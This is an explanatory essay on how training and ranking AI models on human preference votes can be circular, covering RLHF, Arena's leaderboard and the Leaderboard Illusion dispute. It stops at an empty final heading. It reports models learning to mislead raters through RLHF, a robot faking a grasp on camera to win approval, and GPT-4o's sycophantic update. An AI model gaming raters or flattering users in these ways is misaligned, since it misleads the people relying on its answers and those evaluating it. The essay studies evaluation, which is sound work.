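# Circularity in judging AI models by human preference win rates

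## How models are trained on human preferences and ranked by them

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which raters prefer one AI model's answer to another's. AI companies cite win rates as evidence that a new chatbot improves on an old one, and public leaderboards turn millions of such comparisons into a ranking. Developers also use such comparisons to train chatbots to produce the answers people tend to prefer. If wrong answers can persuade raters, both training and ranking will reward those answers, and the ranking may count errors learned in training as progress. This fault, called circularity, is judging a model by a signal that has the same errors as the signal used to train it.

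### Why developers turned to preferences

Some tasks can be scored against ground truth, meaning a correct verdict that doesn't depend on raters' impressions. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. Much of what people ask a chatbot for can't be scored this way. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different company's model, and asks which is better. No test can decide this, but people can usually say which one they like. Lambert points out that they can do so reliably long before they could write the better one themselves.

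The same difficulty came up earlier in robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, a goal that is hard to write as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A robot trained on a simple formula will often score well without doing what people want. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but this doesn't work for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Even then, a person can watch two attempts and choose the better one.

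*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two main reasons for ranking models by live votes instead of fixed tests. Fixed questions leak into training data over time, which makes them unreliable as a test, and for many complex tasks a definitive ground truth is hard to establish or does not exist.

These are good reasons to use preferences where nothing better is available. But in practice, people vote on answers to whatever they typed, including coding and factual questions that have a right answer the rater may not know.

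### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its main parts were in place by 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used them on simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Software then fitted a reward function, which scores behaviour, so that the chosen clips scored higher. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, pushed the robot towards high-scoring behaviour while the contractor continued to compare new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

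This arrangement is meant to save human labour. A learning system of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically watch. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots and game players did, and the fitted function scored the rest.

Language models go through much the same process. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out the steps that OpenAI followed for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

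1. Developers fine-tune a language model, which gives them a starting point that already answers requests tolerably.
2. People compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model is itself a language model, but it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher numbers from the reward model.

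Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers, refit the reward model and go round again.

The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The predicted probability that a rater prefers y to a rival answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

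The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If one answer scores 3 and the other 2, it predicts that raters will choose the first about 73% of the time. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, which here is about 0.31 for the first answer and 1.31 for the second. Over thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the reward model to reduce these penalties, so that its scores better match raters' choices.

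The calculation doesn't record why raters chose an answer. According to Lambert, the single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and the on-screen interface. A wrong answer that wins its comparison raises the scores of similar answers just as a right one would. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. This is sensible for slips of attention, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, because the data can't be used to distinguish such a mistake from a preference.

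### From votes to a leaderboard

The best-known ranking of AI models by human preference is Arena, a website where anyone can compare models for free. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena, run by a company its founders formed in 2025.

A visitor to Arena types their own prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one model seems better. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores out of ten because nobody can make a crowd of strangers grade by the same standard.

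Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula again. In training, the score belongs to one answer to one prompt. On the leaderboard it belongs to a model, across everything visitors asked. The ratings follow the convention of chess, in which a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. For two models with ratings a and b,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A 400-point lead predicts about 91 wins in every 100 decisive votes. Gaps near the top are far smaller, so the rank order makes the field look more spread out than it is. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. A seven-point lead means odds of 1.04 to 1, or a 51% chance that a visitor prefers the leader. Even the fifteenth model, at 1,493, would be expected to win about 45% of its votes against the first.

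Arena adds terms to the formula to correct for biases in the voting. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two recent additions. Since March 2026 the site has converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into anonymous battles partway through, and since 12 May those votes have counted. In these battles, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same company as the model that had produced the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to estimate its size and keep it out of the ratings. Terms for length and formatting work in the same way. The method works only if somebody has identified the bias and can record it for every vote, and it is much easier to record which side of the screen an answer was on than whether the answer was true.

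By January 2024, nine months after its launch, the site had gathered around 240,000 votes. Its text ranking alone now uses 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform. The title refers to annualised revenue from Arena's enterprise business. Arena sells evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks, and tests unreleased models for them under codenames.

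Arena writes in its own history of the site that it has a reputation as "the gold standard of evaluation". An outside publication, The Next Web (2026), similarly called the leaderboard the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models. Arena has also begun to publish rankings that are not based on votes alone. Its ranking for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, uses behaviour such as whether users download the resulting files or have to try again.

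### Correctness, approval and the trained proxy

Three different quantities are in play by this point, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep them apart:

- Correctness is what developers actually want from an answer, at least where a question has a right answer. Establishing it may take a panel of experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale.
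- Approval is a rater's verdict that an answer is good or correct, whether or not it is. It usually comes from one person in a hurry, and people in a hurry miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
- The trained proxy is the automatic stand-in for approval that the model meets in training, normally a reward model. It inherits the weaknesses of the approvals behind it.

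In one experiment, Wen and colleagues measured each quantity on programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in a set averaging 34 per problem. For approval, they used the verdict of a student with Python experience, who had ten minutes to read the program and try it out. They didn't have a large set of human verdicts for training a reward model, so they based the proxy on how the students worked. The students mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the proxy approved any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set.

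This crude rule's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was nearly as high as the students' correlation with one another, which was 0.63. Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at 0.49. Training a model against such a proxy pushes it towards code the students would pass, which is related to working code but not the same.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measures once it becomes a target. Hard optimisation raises the measure in whatever ways work, including ways that do nothing for the underlying goal.

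*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern wording of Goodhart's law to Hoskin in 1996 and many of the ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. In that paper's experiments, as summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges and supplied the true score, while training optimised an imperfect proxy for it. The true score rose at first as the model moved away from its starting point, then fell. Optimising a proxy can therefore help up to a point, but a rising proxy score does not show when that point has passed. The experiments show this pattern with a synthetic stand-in for human judgement, and leave open how soon real raters' errors would make the true score fall.

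*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's June 2017 post announcing its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes an early example with real raters. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it only appeared to be holding it. The raters saw only the video and rated it highly, so the learned reward favored the trick even though the object had not moved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth. The fix was simple, but it depended on someone noticing the trick and seeing what information the raters lacked. A rater with three minutes to check an argument about a long document is in a harder position, and it is less obvious what would help.

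Training and ranking now draw on some of the same votes. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences from Chatbot Arena for one of their question-answering experiments. When the site was called LMArena, it told visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release. In October 2026, Arena (2026) reported on a training method for image generators that combined explicit scoring rubrics with five million of its own votes. The method took one model to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. Pleasing the viewer is much of the purpose of a picture, so the higher ranking may reflect a real improvement. The same result for answers to medical or legal questions would be much harder to interpret.

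## Deciding what a win rate can show

A win rate directly measures how often a particular group of raters preferred one model's answers to a rival's on a particular set of prompts. People usually want to conclude more, for example that a new model is better than the old one at law or debugging. That conclusion depends on how often the raters picked an answer because it was right rather than because it was convincing, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

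### The circularity argument

Set out in steps, the worry about training and ranking on the same kind of votes runs as follows:

1. Raters prefer some wrong answers to right ones, and certain features of an answer, such as a confident tone or a plausible-looking source, make this mistake more likely.
2. Developers trained or selected the model to win raters' approval, either directly or through a reward model fitted to raters' choices.
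3. This made those features more common in the model's wrong answers.
4. The raters behind the win rate make the same mistakes as the raters behind the training.
5. A comparison won through a rater's mistake adds as much to the win rate as any other.
6. Therefore part of the win rate comes from raters' mistakes that training exploited, and the win rate alone doesn't show how large that part is.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, and any of them could be false of a particular model. The developers have a record of how they trained it, but outsiders may not. An evaluator can measure how often raters make mistakes, and whether two groups make the same ones, using answers already known to be right or wrong. Step 5 is true by definition, because a win rate only counts wins.

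Raters would make mistakes, and the win rate could mislead, even if developers never used anyone's votes. But training on approval gives more reason to expect those mistakes to favour the new model. Such training is hard to avoid, because people's judgement enters at almost every stage of development. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace that judgement from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system. They list several bottlenecks, including that people can't verify work beyond their own expertise, which limits both trainers and auditors.

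Training on preferences can make a model more accurate as well as more convincing, so a high win rate may come mostly from real improvement. The circularity argument provides no estimate of that share.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stays the same

The simplest case has one answer at a time and a rater who either approves it or doesn't. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, T the share of correct answers that raters approve, and F the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Approved correct answers then make up cT of the total. Wrong answers make up 1 − c of the total, and raters approve a share F of them, which adds (1 − c)F. So

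approval = cT + (1 − c)F

If a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 70% with no change in accuracy. With no change in how convincing its answers are, the model would have to be right 75% of the time to reach the same rate. Someone who sees only the 70% can't tell which of these happened. Approval can also rise when accuracy falls. If the model were right only 40% of the time, and raters approved 60% of its wrong answers and still 80% of its correct ones, its approval rate would be 68%.

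The same formula can be rearranged as approval = F + c(T − F). The difference T − F determines how much approval a model gains by being right more often. With F at 40%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.4 points of approval, and with F at 60% it adds only 0.2. Convincing wrong answers therefore also weaken the incentive to be correct. If T and F are equal, accuracy has no effect on approval. Epidemiologists face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test carries no information about how common a disease is if it is as likely to come back positive for healthy people as for sick ones.

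Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to judge models, which are AI models that grade answers in place of people. They show that the error can run in either direction. With T at 90% and F at 30%, approval overstates accuracy when fewer than 75% of answers are correct, and understates it above that. If T and F are known, the formula can be solved for accuracy:

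c = (approval − F) / (T − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It requires both rates to be right for the model being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge model grade two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with an answer key. On the biology questions, T − F was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Applying one set of error rates to both models can then be worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, it put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence.

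The same problem arises with human raters. Wen and colleagues measured F before and after RLHF and found that the training changed it, so error rates measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next.

### Winning comparisons without being right more often

Win rates come from comparing two answers. Two models could each be right 60% of the time, independently of each other, with one more persuasive than the other. The more persuasive model might win 85% of comparisons when only its answer is right, 45% when only the other model's answer is right, and 60% when both are right or both are wrong.

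| Which answers are right | Share of comparisons | Persuasive model's wins | Added to its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 60% | 21.6 points |
| Only the persuasive model's | 24% | 85% | 20.4 points |
| Only the rival's | 24% | 45% | 10.8 points |
| Neither | 16% | 60% | 9.6 points |
| Total | 100% | | 62.4% |

The persuasive model wins 62.4% of the time, though it is no more accurate than its opponent. On Arena's scale, that win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.624/0.376), or about 88 points. This is more than twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

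The figures in this example are invented, but the raters aren't careless. When exactly one answer is right, they pick it 85% or 55% of the time, depending on which model gave it, for an average of 70%. The result also doesn't depend much on the assumption that the two models are right or wrong independently of each other. If they were right on exactly the same questions, the persuasive one would still win 60% of the comparisons.

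If the two models were equally persuasive, the same raters would pick the right answer 70% of the time when only one answer was right, and otherwise split evenly. A model that was always right would then beat one that was right 60% of the time in only 58% of comparisons. In this example, persuasiveness raises the win rate more than perfect accuracy does. The persuasive model would still win 58.6% of comparisons if it were right only 40% of the time. The calculation gives it 51% even if it were never right, though raters would presumably notice and the assumed rates would no longer hold.

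### The case for win rates

Supporters of win rates have a theorem on their side. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, asked what a sensible score for a model would look like if all one had was preference data. Their setup has a range of prompts, a model that answers them, a rival chosen by the evaluator, and a probability that raters prefer one given answer to another. They require two things of the score:

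- **Preference-consistency:** with one prompt and one fixed answer from each model, a higher chance that raters prefer a model's answer must mean a higher score.
- **Prevalence-consistency:** the score for a mixture must be the matching weighted average. If 70% of prompts are about code and 30% ask for poems, the overall score is 0.7 times the code score plus 0.3 times the poem score. The same holds for mixtures of the model's own answers and of the rival's.

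They prove that a score meets both requirements if and only if it has this form:

score = average of h(P(raters prefer the model's answer to the rival's))

The average is over prompts and both models' answers, and h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. Preference-consistency ties the score to raters' preferences in each single case. Any collection of prompts and answers is a mixture of such cases, and under prevalence-consistency, averaging is the only way to combine their scores.

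The result rules out some popular alternatives. For example, a model's average reward-model score qualifies only if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but the actual rate among real people may be different.

The theorem leaves the choice of h open, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on every prompt, and another wins 95% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% on the rest. The second has the higher ordinary win rate, at 62.5%. If h is the logarithm, which penalises low probabilities heavily, the first ranks higher.

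The setup does not represent whether an answer is true, and this omission is what matters for circularity. Raters' preferences are taken as given, including preferences for wrong answers, and Zhang and Ranganath limit their conclusion to what can matter "based on preference data alone". A factual test breaks their first requirement because it can score an unpopular answer above a popular one, which is exactly why someone who wants to know about accuracy would run it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the circularity argument.

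Arena's chief executive defended its approach in January 2026, arguing that measuring the real usefulness of AI means putting it "in the hands of real users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company had made a longer case under its old name, LMArena. It said that visitors judge answers to their own prompts without pay, and that they include specialists whom labelling firms can't hire. It also said that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't train a model to memorise the test.

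There are good reasons to let users judge the answers to their own prompts. The paid contractors who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT hadn't written the prompts, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors may have misread what users wanted. When a visitor asks for a gentler email to a landlord, no expert knows better than the visitor what they meant. Tests with fixed answers also miss much of what people do with these models. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what InstructGPT's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

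New prompts only protect against memorisation. A model can win votes just as easily by sounding confident on a new question, and new prompts don't help visitors judge replies they can't check.

Visitors vote after reading the answers, but most effects on them come later. Someone who follows bad tax advice may not find out it was bad until a year later. If AI should be judged by what it does for real people, a vote is a proxy for that too. Arena's behaviour-based ranking for AI agents is a somewhat closer proxy.

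### Where preference is the target and where it is a proxy

How much of this matters depends on the claim. A useful test is whether raters would change their votes if they learned that the answer they chose was wrong. Raters comparing the tone of condolence notes could not learn of such an error, so their preference is what the evaluation is meant to measure. Nearly all raters would change their votes on a tax calculation, so preference there is a proxy for correctness. Many claims involve both kinds of judgment.

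| Claim about a model | Role of preference | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writes in a tone people like | Target | None, if the raters are the intended readers |
| Writes poems people enjoy | Target | None, with the same condition |
| Answers factual questions better | Proxy | Questions with established answers |
| Writes better code | Proxy | Tests of whether the programs work |
| Gives better medical or legal advice | Proxy | Expert review, and what happened to people who followed it |
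| Writes better summaries | Mixed | A check against the original text |
| Explains things more clearly | Mixed | Whether readers can then use the idea correctly |
| Is more helpful overall | Mixed | Separate results for each kind of request |

Readers can tell whether an explanation was easy to follow, but a wrong explanation can be very easy to follow, sometimes because it leaves out complications. Lambert therefore seems only half right to group clarity of explanation with poems and tone as questions that have no right answer.

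Even where preference is the target, a win rate has a limit unrelated to circularity, which is that it measures how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Suppose two users out of three slightly prefer a blunt model and the third finds it unbearable. The blunt model wins 67% of comparisons, although users would be better off on average with the other one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies this loss. It defines "distortion" as the best average benefit to users that training could achieve, divided by the average benefit that training on comparisons achieves.

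Some votes may not express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will give an opinion when asked, whether or not they have one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for this problem in two datasets of ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that ratings can work well when raters agree on what they are judging and already have settled views, and they think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions.

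An evaluator can test whether raters vote consistently by showing some of them the same pair of responses again later, or by rewording the question. Consistent votes don't show that raters understood the question the same way, because one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean kind.

### Why new raters may not break the circle

A common remedy is to use raters who had no part in the training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against evaluating a model only with the reward model used to train it. Its suggested alternatives include fresh human preferences and factual checks, which catch different faults. Fresh raters will expose the reward model's own quirks, such as a high score for some odd phrase that no person likes. But if the people who supplied the training data are fooled by invented sources, fresh raters may well be fooled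 too, so catching those sources takes a factual check.

InstructGPT is the standard historical example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to supply the training comparisons and carry out the main evaluation. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. To check whether OpenAI had fitted the model to these 40 people's tastes, the researchers hired a second group from the same vendors, who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the first group's screening test. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

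A second experiment had a similar result. The researchers split the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the left-out group.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT wasn't simply overfitted to its training labelers, and the evidence supports that. But it doesn't show that either group of labelers judged correctly. If both groups made the same mistakes, the results would look just like this, since a reward model that had learned one group's mistakes would predict the other's quite well. The new labelers agreed with each other slightly more often than the original ones did (77.3% against 72.6%), but they could have agreed on wrong answers.

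Labelers who follow the same instructions can also make the same errors. The researchers told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. For example, it said there was no way to predict accurately what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. New labelers given the same instructions would probably reward that reply too.

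Testing truthfulness separately gave better evidence about it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, most of the InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3. The smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though the new labelers, like the old ones, strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to GPT-3. These results are compatible because the labelers judged responses to customers' prompts, not to TruthfulQA questions, but they show that a model can satisfy a new group of raters without becoming more truthful.

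Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't correct an error they tend to share. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority vote of 101 raters will approve it about 98% of the time. More votes reduce random error, which in this case makes the wrong verdict more likely.

New raters can break the circle only if they catch errors that the old raters missed. One of the reward models Wen and colleagues used was built from votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and they hired people from a freelancing site to check answers about long passages. These new raters approved more of the language model's wrong answers after it was trained with that reward model than before.

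## Finding out whether the model was trained or selected on the same kind of votes

The circularity argument applies to a model only if its developer trained or selected it on judgements like those behind the win rate. Votes can affect a model in several ways, some of which do not appear in a list of training data.

### How votes get into a model

The most direct route is to train on conversations from the voting site itself. Under LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers who tested an unreleased model received its rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still provides for sharing conversations from these tests with developers to "help them improve their models". A developer that runs its model on its own servers also receives every prompt that visitors send to it. Even without the votes, it can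 use those prompts, for example, to decide how much of each kind of training data to include or to write synthetic examples that resemble them.

A developer can also train a reward model on the votes and then use that model to train the chatbot. Nvidia has disclosed doing this for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It trained the reward model on a preference dataset, HelpSteer3, along with synthetic safety data and part of a published set of Arena votes. It used the same mixture for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), with a bonus for concise answers to discourage the model from winning by length. Any Arena win rate for these models therefore comes from a site where some of the earlier votes helped to shape them.

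Developers can also fit a model to votes without including any in its training data. They can track the model's leaderboard results and adjust its style until visitors like it better, or they can test many versions and publish the most popular one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of a case in which it used user approval both to train a model and to test it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, which means it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

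OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it's unclear how much of the problem that data caused.

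Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. In such tests, it usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results suggested that users liked the update. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so an increase in thumbs-up would have been weak evidence that its answers were better.

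OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good too, though none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some staff who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the numbers over their impressions and launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as wrong. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

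The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that a version labelled "HH" did best in the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team that handled the chatbot's tone reportedly called HH too sycophantic before launch, whereas OpenAI says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave users' approval more weight than the staff's doubts.

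OpenAI promised several changes. It would:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when A/B tests looked good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- invite some users to try new versions early
- list known limitations when it announced updates

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The sycophancy tests and the power to block a launch address circularity most directly, because they bring in evidence other than users' approval. Early testers may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else, and users can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

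### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model and have to choose one. If they choose by votes, the winner's score will tend to be too high, even when the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck and they pick the version with the highest.

Suppose N variants have the same true rating, and each measured rating differs from it by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest measured rating will exceed the true one by

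excess = σ × e(N)

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The size of σ depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half of its n decisive votes, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n, and each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale. This makes σ about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the fewest that Arena accepts before it lists a model, and about 6.3 points after 3,000.

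| Equally good variants tested | e(N) | Average excess, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. Testing 5 variants with 3,000 votes each inflates the chosen variant's score, on average, by about the gap between first and second place on Arena's text ranking in November 2026. Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias, so combining 3,000 of them with the 3,000 cast before it halves the average excess, and counting only the later votes removes it.

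Real variants differ in how much visitors like them, and fresh votes can't remove the advantage that comes from those differences. Suppose 27 variants are equally accurate but some are more charming, so that their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 1,000 votes each, the top scorer would on average be about 46 points above the group's mean. About 11 of those points would be luck, which fresh votes would remove. The other 35 would remain because visitors prefer that variant, although it's no more accurate than the others.

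Closely related variants may gain less from luck than the table suggests, because on a fixed test they answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be before it counts as statistical evidence. In their examples, 27 related variants raised that threshold as much as 5 to 19 independent variants would, depending on how similar they were. On Arena, different visitors judge the variants on different prompts, so the effects of chance on their scores are probably closer to independent.

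Even when nobody tests models privately, the top score in a ranking is likely to be somewhat overstated. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score selects for favourable noise as well as ability.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few companies benefit from this kind of selection. They used records of about two million battles and examined 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena published a reply disputing most of their main claims.

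| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Reply by Arena |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few companies test many variants privately. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. |
| Testing 10 variants and publishing the best can add about 100 points. | The gain is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it falls to zero as fresh votes arrive. |
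| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. |
| A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The most for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. | Arena shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and its policy says so. |
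| OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. All 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. | Open models made up 40.9%. The low figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by up to 112%. | The experiment used Arena-Hard, a static test of 500 prompts scored by a judge model, with no human votes. |

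Arena has the better case on how much of a boost luck gives. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's 11. The paper isn't consistent on this point, since it also gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. It accepts that real variants differ in quality, and says that helping to select the best one is "part of a benchmark's job". That's fair if the aim is to find the model that visitors like most. But a developer who then presents the winner as more accurate has the same problem as with the 27 equally accurate variants, where more votes would only confirm the lead.

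The two sides hardly disagree about the identical copies. As Arena says, a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer who may publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them.

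The dispute over data shares is mostly about how to categorize models. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, which received 8.9% of the data, separately from other downloadable models, which received 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. Proprietary models received roughly 60% on either count. Extra data can be useful because prompts recur. For example, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

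Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The 112% figure is the relative increase from the lowest to the highest, a difference of 26.4 percentage points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

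Arena is right that this experiment didn't measure human votes. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. They did find that a win rate can more than double while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, barely changes. This doesn't show that the extra wins came from persuasive mistakes, because practice on the kinds of requests that visitors make could have improved the answers to those requests in ways MMLU wouldn't detect.

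The count of private variants is also approximate, because the researchers identified anonymous models by asking each one which company had made it. However, Arena didn't dispute the figure of 27 in its reply, and Singh and colleagues kept the finding in their slides for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, later that year.

They had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena's current policy still allows any number within the system's capacity and reports their results privately. If a developer tested a model anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. These rules reduce the effect of luck on scores, but a reader of the leaderboard still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

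### Llama 4 Maverick

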